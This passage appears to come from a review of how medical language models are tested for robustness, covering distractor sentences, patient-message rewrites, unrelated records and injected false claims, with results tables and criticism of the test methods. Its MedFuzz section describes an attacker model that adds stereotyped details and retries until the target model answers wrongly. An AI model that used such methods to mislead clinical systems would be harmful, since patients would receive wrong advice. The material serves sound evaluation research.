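| Candidate | Probability of correct option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| Second | 40% | 55% | 0.32 |
| Third | 20% | 70% | 1.25 |

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the wrong option's probability to the correct option's. It is negative for the first sentence, which leaves the answer correct, and positive for the other two. The third sentence goes into the test, usually immediately before the question.

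One of the chosen sentences mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The correct answer is smudge cells, fragile white blood cells that burst on the slide and suggest a form of leukaemia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched to teardrop cells, which are misshapen red cells. When it reasoned in writing, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

All nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 points on each form of distractor. The table shows six of these models, with results averaged across the two forms.

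| Model | Clean accuracy | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 74.6% | 65.5% | 55.1% |

When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it lost 20.5 points on MEDQA-TD instead of 29.7, but it still scored below its clean score without reasoning. In MedDistractQA, however, Vishwanath and colleagues found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, known as distillation, reduced both its clean accuracy and its robustness. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how the model learned to do it.

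Each distractor in MEDQA-TD targets a specific wrong option, so the test can also show which wrong answers replaced the correct ones. With distractors added, the models chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as on the clean questions. MedGemma 27B chose it in 12.5% of the clean questions and 38.3% of those with a nonliteral distractor. The targeted option's share of that model's errors rose from just under half to about four fifths. This concentration is good evidence that the models took the added sentence as a reason to pick a particular answer, since mere confusion would have spread the new errors across all the wrong options.

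### Worst cases and typical cases

MEDQA-TD uses the most damaging of up to 24 sentences for each question, and that sentence does much more damage than a typical one. A loss of 20 or 30 points therefore doesn't mean that a stray remark will mislead a model in a fifth or a third of consultations. If each of 24 sentences had an independent 10% chance of changing an answer, at least one would change it in 1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92% of questions. Choosing the worst sentence also raises the failure rate in the real test, but by less than in this example, because the candidate sentences for a question resemble one another.

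Hong and colleagues measured the effect of selecting distractors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by replacing the chosen distractor with one drawn at random from the same candidates. Choosing which wrong option to target lowered the models' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points, and choosing the wording lowered them by another 3.5 to 6.1, so selection accounts for roughly 7 to 12 points of the total loss.

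MEDQA-TD contains the sentences that most misled GPT-OSS-120B, and another model might have done even worse with sentences chosen against it. The same sentences also mislead nine other models, which suggests that they exploit a shared weakness. This kind of test is a good way to find such a weakness or to compare defences against it. To estimate how many errors a hospital should expect, a tester would need a random sample of the remarks its patients make.

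### MedFuzz

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that went further by letting the attacker revise failed attempts. The attacker, GPT-4, adds patient details such as income, habits or country of origin to a MedQA question. Its instructions are to mislead the target model through stereotypes and misconceptions without changing the correct answer. If the target still answers correctly, the attacker uses the target's reasoning and confidence in each option to work out why the attempt failed, then tries again, up to five times.

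GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored around or above the human average of 76.6% after five attempts by the attacker. Even these drops in accuracy are hard to interpret, because the attacker succeeds if a model answers wrongly just once in five tries, and the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers vary. A model that randomly gave a wrong answer 5% of the time would fail at least once in five tries on 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of questions, even if the added details had no effect.

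Ness and colleagues recognised the problem and devised a test for individual cases. They had GPT-4 write 30 control versions of an attack, with the same sentence structure but harmless details. For example, a detail about immigrant parents from a region where the blood disorder haemoglobin C is common was replaced with one about researchers in a region where malaria is common. If the original attack changes the target model's probability of answering correctly more than nearly all the controls do, the content of the details is probably responsible. Of the cases that the team's doctors picked out as interesting, only one clearly met this standard.

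That case, about a six-year-old African American boy with anaemia and severe bone pain, has another weakness, which is that some of the added details are relevant to the diagnosis. The correct answer is sickle cell disease. The attacker added a poor family, frequent hospital visits and herbal remedies, but also the parents' region of origin, a family history of thalassaemia and a sibling with a form of it. The target model switched its answer to haemoglobin C. Under the formal rule in the previous section, the income and the remedies are irrelevant, but the parents' origin and the family history are not, since both haemoglobin C and thalassaemia are inherited. Ness and colleagues accept that these details make some wrong options more likely. The blood film still favours sickle cell disease, but the test that would separate the disorders appears in the question only as a picture, which a text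 model cannot process.

Cai and colleagues object more generally that an attacker that keeps rewriting a case until the model fails will tend to change the clinical facts, and that nobody checks whether it has. The second point is slightly unfair, because doctors on the MedFuzz team did review ten successful attacks from one run, but that is far too few to confirm the accuracy figures.

MedFuzz also considers whether a doctor could spot a misled answer from its explanation. When an attack changed the answer of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details in about 10% to 20% of cases, and in most cases it left out at least one. Some of those answers may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports similar evidence from a graduate economics exam. A red herring sharply lowered both accuracy and the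 share of answers with correct reasoning, but the final answer still followed from the reasoning shown in 84.6% of responses, compared with 85.9% without the red herring. GPT-4o's open appeal to a "hint" made its mistake easier to spot, but many misled answers will look like any other.

### Answers without options

Multiple-choice questions are an odd way to test software that will mostly write free text. The list of options can make a model harder to distract, because it has only a few answers to choose from, or easier to distract, because an added irrelevant sentence can echo one of them.

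*Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?* (Safrai, Azaria and colleagues, 2024) was the first medical test of this kind to include free-text answers. The researchers recruited 35 people online to write sentences as if chatting to a friend, about things like a bicycle ride or a good book. They then put one of these after every sentence of 122 licensing-exam questions. ChatGPT-3.5's score fell from 72.1% to 68.9% on multiple-choice questions, a difference that could be chance, and from 61.5% to 44.3% on free-text questions. ChatGPT-4 scored the same with and without the small talk in both formats. With 122 questions and one doctor marking the answers, the study could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

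Cai and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, using 512 MedQA cases with the answer options removed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten sentences about each patient's everyday life and scattered them through the case. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell the most, from 38.9% to 29.5%. Scores fell by 2.4 points for MedGemma 27B, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, which went from 80.9% to 79.4%. None of these three drops was statistically significant, but the researchers used a test that treats the clean and altered cases as unrelated samples. A paired test would have been better at detecting small drops.

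In one case, a 61-year-old man has failing kidneys and mottled, purplish feet two weeks after doctors threaded a catheter into his heart and placed a stent. The likely cause is cholesterol that broke loose from an artery wall during the procedure. The added sentences mention that he has just had granite countertops installed in his kitchen. GPT-OSS-120B identified the countertops as irrelevant and gave the right diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B linked the granite to silica, a risk factor for the autoimmune disease scleroderma, and diagnosed a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma. The link between silica and scleroderma is real, but the evidence comes mainly from people who breathe in the dust at work, and this man is an accountant. Llama had no answer option to echo, and connected the countertops to the wrong diagnosis on its own.

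Two studies extend these tests to other kinds of output. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) covers 44,000 simulations in which models scored patients' risk of hospitalization. Irrelevant features caused statistically significant shifts in the scores in nearly every setting, though with so many simulations even a trivial shift can be significant. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests a model that works towards a diagnosis in steps, and compares the outcome with and without irrelevant text. A case counts as changed if the final diagnoses differ, or if the model reaches a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. Exam questions cannot reveal the second kind of change because they always require an answer.

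### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published results for the frontier models of late 2026 on MedDistractQA, MEDQA-TD or a similar test with added sentences, with either multiple-choice or free-text answers. The nearest evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85 when the input also contained unrelated earlier reports. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with distractors in *CLEAR*, but their distractors are additional wrong answer options, so the results don't show how the model handles irrelevant sentences.

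Newer models would probably lose little accuracy on MedDistractQA, because robustness has closely tracked accuracy without distractors. Their performance on MEDQA-TD is harder to predict but would be easy to measure, since the questions are public.

### Choices in building a test

Vishwanath and colleagues call the distractors in MedDistractQA "comically irrelevant". One example is a mention of an aunt's fish having a heart attack. Patients rarely say such things, but nobody will argue that absurd sentences matter to the case. It is harder to confirm that realistic sentences are irrelevant, because patients tend to mention things that might matter, such as a relative's diabetes or a new medicine. A tester can get closer to real speech by using sentences from recorded consultations, but then has to check each one against the case.

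The proportion of irrelevant text is also unrealistically low. A distractor in MEDQA-TD adds 16 to 20 words to a vignette of about 100, so roughly a sixth of the text is irrelevant. In the Sydney consultations that Quiroz and colleagues studied, doctors needed only about a tenth of the words for their notes.

Adding more distractors does more harm, but only up to a point. In the free-text test by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.5 points with one everyday sentence, 9.6 with five and 9.4 with ten. Mixtral 8x7B lost 1.7, 4.8 and 5.6. The shifts in the psychiatric risk scores also levelled off after a few irrelevant features. Hong and colleagues found that when an added sentence pointed to a particular wrong answer, inserting further irrelevant remarks weakened its influence.

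The distractor's position can change the result as much as the choice of model. All nine models that Hong and colleagues tested did worst when the distractor came at the end of the vignette, by 4.1 to 10.5 points compared with the beginning or the middle. MEDQA-TD puts it at the end by default, so its headline losses are also worst cases for position. Cai and colleagues found that scattering ten everyday sentences hurt performance more than inserting them as a block, by 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 for Mixtral. Testers should randomize the position or report results for each position separately.

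A control version helps show that the meaning of the added sentence caused the drop in accuracy, not just its length. Cai and colleagues replaced every character of their ten sentences with a blank space, and accuracy returned almost exactly to its level on the unmodified questions. A neutral sentence of the same length and structure, like the controls in MedFuzz, would be a stricter comparison, because any new sentence may affect a model more than blank space does.

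The hardest requirement is proving that the correct answer hasn't changed, because a model told to write irrelevant sentences may still write relevant ones. Hong and colleagues had two reviewers judge 100 altered questions, and Cai and colleagues had one experienced clinician judge 51 cases. Neither check revealed a changed answer. But when a random sample of *n* cases contains no changed answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 3% for the first sample and 6% for the second, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

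If 3% of the altered questions are faulty, they could account for all of a 1.5-point loss in accuracy, but only a small part of a 25-point loss. The strongest models lose so little that testers can check for this directly. A loss of 1.3 points on 1,273 questions is a net loss of about 17 answers, and two doctors could read every altered question on which the model changed its answer. Testers should mix in questions on which its answer stayed the same and hide all the model's answers, so that the doctors cannot excuse a failure by calling the question faulty.

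## Changing the wording and format of patient messages

A model can give two patients with the same illness different advice because one of them types badly or writes in capitals. Researchers test for this by rewriting the patient's message, without adding details or changing the medical facts, and comparing the model's recommendations. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these tests, which covers three everyday decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a resource such as a blood test, scan or referral.

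### Nine versions of each message

The messages came from two collections. OncQA pairs GPT-4's summaries of invented cancer patients with a question from each patient. The other collection consists of health questions that people posted on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The researchers removed cases in which sex matters medically, such as prostate cancer, and made nine altered versions of each remaining message:

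- Gender swapped: a woman becomes a man, or the reverse.
- Gender removed: "they" replaces "he" or "she", and "individual" replaces "woman".
- Uncertain language: hedges such as "maybe" and "I think".
- Colourful language: exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really".
- Exclamation marks in place of full stops.
- Typing errors: wrong or extra letters at 3% of positions, chosen at random.
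- Extra spaces: one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions.
- Everything in upper case.
- Everything in lower case.

One patient taking immunotherapy for melanoma asks whether a new rash on her arms and legs is a side effect. The uncertain version of her message starts "I think I've developed a rash", and the colourful one starts "Oh god". The version with typing errors has mistakes in four of its 30 words.

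Most of the changes stand for groups of patients. Swapped gender stands for women, and removed gender for non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns. Uncertain language stands for people with health anxiety, and colourful language for people with a dramatic manner. Typing errors and stray spaces stand for people with limited English or little experience of computers, though faulty software can also produce them. Some changes match their group only loosely. For example, people writing in a second language make mistakes in grammar and word choice, but the test's typing errors are random letters.

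Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each wrote three free-text replies to every message, at a setting that makes replies vary. Llama-3-8B then extracted a yes or no for each of the three decisions from every reply.

### Three measures of changed care

Gourabathina and colleagues count changed recommendations in three ways:

treatment shift rate = cases whose answer changes ÷ all cases

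reduced care rate = cases whose answer changes from more care to less ÷ all cases

reduced care errors rate = labelled cases whose answer changes from more care to less, although a clinician recommended more ÷ all labelled cases

An answer changes to recommending less care when the model starts telling the patient to manage at home, or stops advising them to see a clinician or have a test. The treatment shift rate is the flip rate applied to recommendations. The other two rates also account for the direction of the change and whether it was a mistake.

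To allow for the noise floor, the researchers compare each rate with the rate they get when the model answers the original messages again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers 100 messages, 50 of which have a clinician's label. After a rewrite, 20 answers change, 12 towards less care and eight towards more. Five of the 12 are for patients whom a clinician had judged to need the care. When the model answers the original messages again, 12 answers change, six towards less care and six towards more. Two of the six changes towards less care are for patients judged to need it.

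| Measure | After the rewrite | Original run again | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment shift rate | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% | 8 points |
| Reduced care rate | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% | 6 points |
| Reduced care errors rate | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% | 6 points |

### How the recommendations changed

On the self-management question, all nine rewrites changed significantly more answers than a plain re-run did. The table gives the effects in percentage points above that baseline. The column for more care is, by definition, the difference between the two columns before it.

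| Rewrite | All shifts | Towards less care | Towards more care | Wrongly less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
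| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Reported average | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

On average, then, the share of patients whom the models wrongly told to manage at home rose by about 4 percentage points, but the effect varied by rewrite. Lower case moved answers almost entirely towards less care. Typing errors moved them mostly towards more care, and the smaller shift towards less care could be chance. Colourful language had the largest effect, but it was split almost evenly between more and less care, so the advice became much less stable without becoming much less cautious overall.

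MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. That range covers shifts both towards and away from self-management, and the increase was smaller than reported.

The evidence of a push towards less care is clearer for advice on whether to see a clinician. Compared with a plain re-run, the average rewrite raised the rate of shifts by only 2.8 points but the rate of shifts towards less care by 3.8 points, so shifts towards more care must have become rarer. Wrongly dropped visits rose by 2.7 points, and the corresponding errors for tests and referrals rose by 1.6 points.

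Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because the rewrites also corrected some answers.

These figures rest on few patients. The filtered collections contain 61 and 147 messages, 208 in total, although the paper reports 225. Clinicians labelled 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit ones. If those proportions hold for the filtered sets, there were about 137 labelled patients, and 4.1% of them is between five and six people. Repeated runs on four models make the average steadier but don't add patients.

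Another discrepancy is that the nine shift rates for self-management average 7.7 points, not the reported 7.3. The researchers repeated the test at a setting meant to remove random variation. They assumed that unaltered messages would produce no changes at this setting, but their table lists a 24% shift for those messages. The repeat test therefore can't confirm the main result.

Using a small model to prepare the test adds some risk of error. Llama-3-8B made the four rewrites of gender and tone and also extracted the recommendations. The researchers checked its work by hand, but in their own example of a message with gender removed, the record still lists "Gender: male", even though the patient was originally a woman.

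### Diagnosis in conversations and summaries

A further experiment used 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. Gourabathina and colleagues applied seven of the changes and left out the two changes of tone because clinicians had written these cases. The models had to diagnose the patient from the written case, a single exchange with a simulated patient, a longer conversation, or a summary of that conversation.

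| Format | Average loss of diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written case | 7.5 points |
| Single exchange | 6.9 points |
| Longer conversation | 7.6 points |
| Summary of the conversation | 7.2 points |

Performance fell as much on the written cases as in conversation, although the paper concludes that conversation amplifies the problem. The drops were also similar across very different rewrites. In the written cases, swapping gender lowered scores by 7.7 points, lower case by 7.7 and upper case by 8.0. Any departure from the original text may disrupt these models, or the drops may come from some other difference between the original and altered runs. A harmless control rewrite would help detect such a difference.

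Researchers can also change the format while keeping the facts roughly the same. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) turned 100 written cases into conversations between two AI agents, and then into summaries. The models' average recommendations stayed much the same, while those of the human readers changed more. However, changing the format is a less clean test than changing capital letters, because a summary can lose facts and a changed recommendation may then be reasonable.

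### Women, and patients a model takes for women

In *The Medium is the Message*, the rewrites changed recommendations about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and the models more often dropped a visit that a woman needed. Self-management advice changed more often for men in several versions, but the models wrongly told a larger proportion of women to manage at home. With extra spaces, errors were about 7 percentage points more common for women than for men.

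The result for extra spaces needs checking because the published example has the word "male" twice in the middle of a woman's message. This may be a typesetting error, but if the test messages also contained the word, the models were reacting to more than extra spaces.

More generally, the women and men in these collections had different illnesses and wrote different messages, so comparing them is not the same as comparing counterfactual pairs. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up study, helps separate the effect of the gender label from these differences because it also swapped patients' genders. Most gaps between women and men in that study were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was MedGemma 27B, which was 8.5 points less accurate for women when judging whether a patient should see a clinician. After the swap, it was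 still 5.5 points less accurate for the same patients, now described as men. If the gender label had caused the whole gap, the swap would have reversed it, so most of the gap seems to come from the cases themselves.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared the patients it took for women with those it took for men. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, but the two groups still received different care after the rewrites. Deleting gender from a record evidently doesn't guarantee equal treatment, just as leaving race out of the cost-prediction algorithm did not.

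It is harder to say whether the guess caused the difference. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any patient it assumed was a woman. It may treat patients as less urgent when it assumes they are women, or it may guess "woman" when a case looks less urgent. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change a cue that affects the guess but is unrelated to the illness.

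### From writing habits to unequal care

Even a model that infers nothing about its patients can harm one group more than another, as with typing errors and people writing in a second language. The size of the gap is a simple product:

gap between groups = difference in how often they write that way × extra errors when they do

Writing messages in lower case raised the rate of wrong advice to manage at home by 4.6 percentage points. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 60% of one group and 20% of another write in lower case. The first group's rate of wrong advice would then be 1.8 points higher (0.4 × 4.6), which means about 18 more patients in every thousand wrongly told to stay at home. A test that only swapped names or genders would miss this gap, because the model would respond identically to the two versions of each message.

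A hospital could largely close this gap by standardising capital letters and spacing before the model reads the message. Inferred gender is harder to deal with. Earlier research associates both hedging and colourful language with women writers, so a model can infer a patient's probable gender from tone and respond to that. Rewriting every message in a neutral tone might hide the cue, but it could also remove something the doctor needs to know.

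### Whether the rewrite keeps the meaning

Capital letters and stray spaces give no information about an illness, but tone sometimes does. A patient who writes "I think I had chest pain" provides weaker evidence of chest pain than one who is certain, and "really bad" may mean that the pain is worse. Under the formal rule, a model may have good reason to respond to either kind of wording. The 2025 study's clearest evidence of a weakness in the models therefore comes from changes to typing errors, spaces and letter case, which shifted self-management answers by 5.4 to 7.0 points.

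It is difficult to check automatically whether a rewritten message keeps its original meaning. Many tests use a text-similarity score, but "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check. They kept a rewrite only if a language model trained to recognise logical implication found that the original and the rewrite implied each other. A second model then reviewed the rewrites, and a clinical expert audited them. Across 16 open-weight models, medical training did not reliably make answers more or less stable when the wording changed.

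*Sense and Sensitivity* used doctors' decisions instead. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then repeated their analysis on the cases where the majority verdict had stayed the same across versions. Colourful language had originally lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. On the stable cases, it lowered accuracy on the three decisions by 3.0, 8.1 and 5.2 points, an average of 5.4, or about half the original loss. The researchers acknowledge that two messages can get the same yes or no without meaning the same thing.

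The rewrites in this study were also much milder. GPT-4o added at most one or two intensifiers to a sentence, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" Even these small edits changed some recommendations, which is more worrying than a change in response to "Oh god".

### Later tests and newer models

The five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* differed widely. The last column averages the results for four rewrites (gender swapped, gender removed, colourful, and uncertain), including only cases with stable verdicts.

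| Model | Accuracy on original messages | Average loss after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 14.2 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | 1.3 points |

Accuracy predicted stability poorly here, unlike in the tests with added sentences. Qwen2.5-32B was as accurate as Llama-3.3-70B on the original messages but lost nearly four times as much accuracy when the messages were changed. MedGemma was the most stable model but the least accurate. For comparison, always choosing the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 86%.

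The errors also differed in direction. In the 2025 study, the rewrites often moved models towards less care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. The method may explain part of the difference, because the earlier study extracted recommendations from free-text replies, whereas the later one asked directly for a yes or no. When Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues also asked directly, GPT-4 and other models similar to those in the first study almost never recommended self-management. The evidence that tone can change a recommendation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads to undertreatment.

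Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the nine rewrites on the strongest models of 2026. Even recent papers often test old models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that changes in sentence structure lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but it tested GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, a small medical language model that predates ChatGPT.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received summaries of clinical trials and a question about a treatment, phrased positively ("Does X work for Y?") or negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model then judged whether two replies drew the same conclusion from the trials. Replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and replies to opposite framings agreed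 72.0% of the time, so the framing effect was small compared with the disagreement already present when the question stayed the same. The effect grew in longer conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%.

Plain language by itself made no significant difference in that study. "Womb cancer" worked about as well as "uterine carcinosarcoma". But the study gave every model the relevant trials, whichever words the patient used. A chatbot that has to search for evidence might find different studies for the two phrases.

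## Adding unrelated records and misleading claims

A long medical record contains many facts that are irrelevant to the current decision, and usually a few false statements. A model can ignore a true report about a patient's knee when it reads a chest X-ray, but it has to check a false claim that the patient must not take a certain drug. A model may do only one of these tasks well, so each needs its own test.

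### Unrelated reports beside a chest X-ray

In May 2026, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* reported how old reports, most of them about other parts of the body, affected eight models. Each of the 1,000 cases paired a chest X-ray with text from the patient's record, and the model had to classify the X-ray as normal or abnormal. The researchers placed up to five earlier reports before the case: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray.

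| Model | Accuracy with no added reports | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The two frontier models' performance barely changed, while that of some small open-weight models fell considerably. Medical training did not reliably prevent this, since MedGemma 1.5 did much worse than the version it replaced. The researchers also worded the question in four ways. With the reports present, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same answers to all four (agreement of 0.95 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but LLaVA 1.5's agreement was only 0.23.

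This test is harsher than the word "unrelated" suggests, because GPT-5 wrote the added reports under instructions to contradict the case. If the chest X-ray was abnormal, every added report was normal, and vice versa. Real records don't all contradict the correct answer like this, so the losses are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

The previous chest X-ray is also somewhat relevant. An enlarged heart usually stays enlarged, so a report of one six months ago makes one today more likely. Under the formal rule for relevance, the report is weak evidence that the model should consider and then overrule. The scores with five reports include it, so they combine how well the model ignores noise with how well it weighs outdated evidence.

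### Retrieved passages and long profiles

Retrieval can add unrelated material without anyone choosing it. In their work on MedDistractQA, Vishwanath and colleagues gave models textbook passages to consult, with effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The passages were presumably accurate, but an accurate page about the wrong disease is still a distraction. A distractor can also make the search worse. If a case includes an aunt's remark about low blood sugar, a system that searches for words in the case may fetch a page on hypoglycaemia, and the model then has two misleading passages instead of one.

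Irrelevant facts can also accumulate in a structured record. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* began with 50 invented patients, each described by 15 relevant features, then added as many as 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour, pet preference and recycling habits. Four models scored each patient's risk of hospitalization. Under all four prompt styles tested, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point as the number of irrelevant facts grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable trend under most prompts, and Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

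One of these facts, coffee drinking, might well matter to a psychiatrist. About a quarter of the invented patients had bipolar disorder. Caffeine disturbs sleep, and lost sleep can set off a manic episode.

### When the report contradicts the image

The X-ray researchers also set text against image. They kept each X-ray but replaced its text with a report from a patient with the opposite finding, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the image. Accuracy fell below 0.35 for every model, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5 went from 0.83 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.83 to 0.17. (The paper gives GPT-5 a negative flip rate of 61.9% here. That must be too low, because a fall from 0.83 to 0.18 means that at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong.)

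A model that ignored the image would get almost exactly these scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 83% of the time with text alone. If every text then pointed to the opposite answer, a model that relied on the text would be right 17% of the time.

Is this an error of filtering? I​t hardly fits the description, because a report that states the diagnosis is usually among the best evidence in the file. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the image alone. Suppose that its errors with text and with images are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the text is right are

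(0.83 × 0.33) ÷ (0.17 × 0.67) = 2.4 to 1.

In ordinary practice, a model that reads images this poorly would do better to follow the report, but in this experiment following the report always gave the wrong answer. The text also had an advantage over the images, because the correct answers in this collection come from software that reads radiologists' reports.

The models failed to check the report against the image, which is a serious fault. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays expects an independent opinion, and a model that repeats the accompanying text would miss a report filed under the wrong patient. Telling the models to give priority to the image made no meaningful difference. A radiologist who noticed such a conflict would point it out and ask whose report it was, but the models could not do this because the test accepted only "yes" or "no".

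### Five kinds of false claim

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims on a much larger scale. It used 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five collections, including MedQA. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence supporting every wrong option, and each question uses one of five kinds of false content. The last column gives the negative flip rate, averaged over all models, when the model sees a single false sentence.

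| False content | Example | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented exception or contraindication | The mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| False threshold | Metoprolol suits any heart attack patient whose systolic pressure stays above 90 | 60.9% |
| Reversed order or relationship | A sepsis protocol puts the antibiotic before the confirming scan | 53.4% |
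| Misread clue | Weakness and darkened skin indicate a vitamin deficiency | 50.4% |
| Incidental detail made to look important | A recent eyelid blister means that herpes has infected the eye | 20.9% |

The sentence also takes one of three forms: a plain statement with no source, a belief held by the patient or a relative, or an instruction from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

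The claims come in two versions. In the focused version, the model sees one false sentence supporting one wrong option. In the mixed version, it sees a false sentence for every wrong option and a true sentence for the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two reasoning levels, for a total of 11 configurations. Adding one false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%, with a negative flip rate of 51.5%. Most of the answers that went from correct to incorrect moved to the option the sentence supported, so the models were following the claim, not just making random errors.

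With mixed evidence, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the clean questions, but the negative flip rate was 18.7%. Accuracy barely changed because, on average across the models, about 12 questions in every hundred went from right to wrong, while about 11 went from wrong to right, helped by the true sentence.

Accuracy on the clean questions was also a poor predictor of resistance to false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 83.5% and 81.3% on those questions at their higher reasoning settings, but adding one false sentence overturned 65.0% of Gemini's correct answers and 36.1% of GPT-5.4's. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's flip rate slightly, from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

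The source of the claim made the largest difference. Claims from an authority overturned 69.5% of correct answers and unattributed claims 65.2%, compared with 18.5% for claims from patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned correct answers in response to 94.1% of false claims from authorities but only 13.9% of those from patients. A model that corrects patients may therefore still accept a false rule pasted into the record.

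### Faulty questions and obedient models

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions. They judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of them and the added claim clearly false in only 73.0%. If the first figure holds for the whole benchmark, nearly 16% of the questions are faulty. Even if the models had changed their answers on every faulty question, they would still have abandoned the correct answer on more than 40% of the sound ones. The main result therefore still holds, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

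An exam candidate is allowed to doubt what a patient in the question says, but not what the question itself states as fact. So the low flip rate for patients' claims suggests that a model may only be following the rules of the exam when it accepts an unattributed false statement. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test with a warning that the added context might be false or misleading, and the flip rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Exam rules can therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

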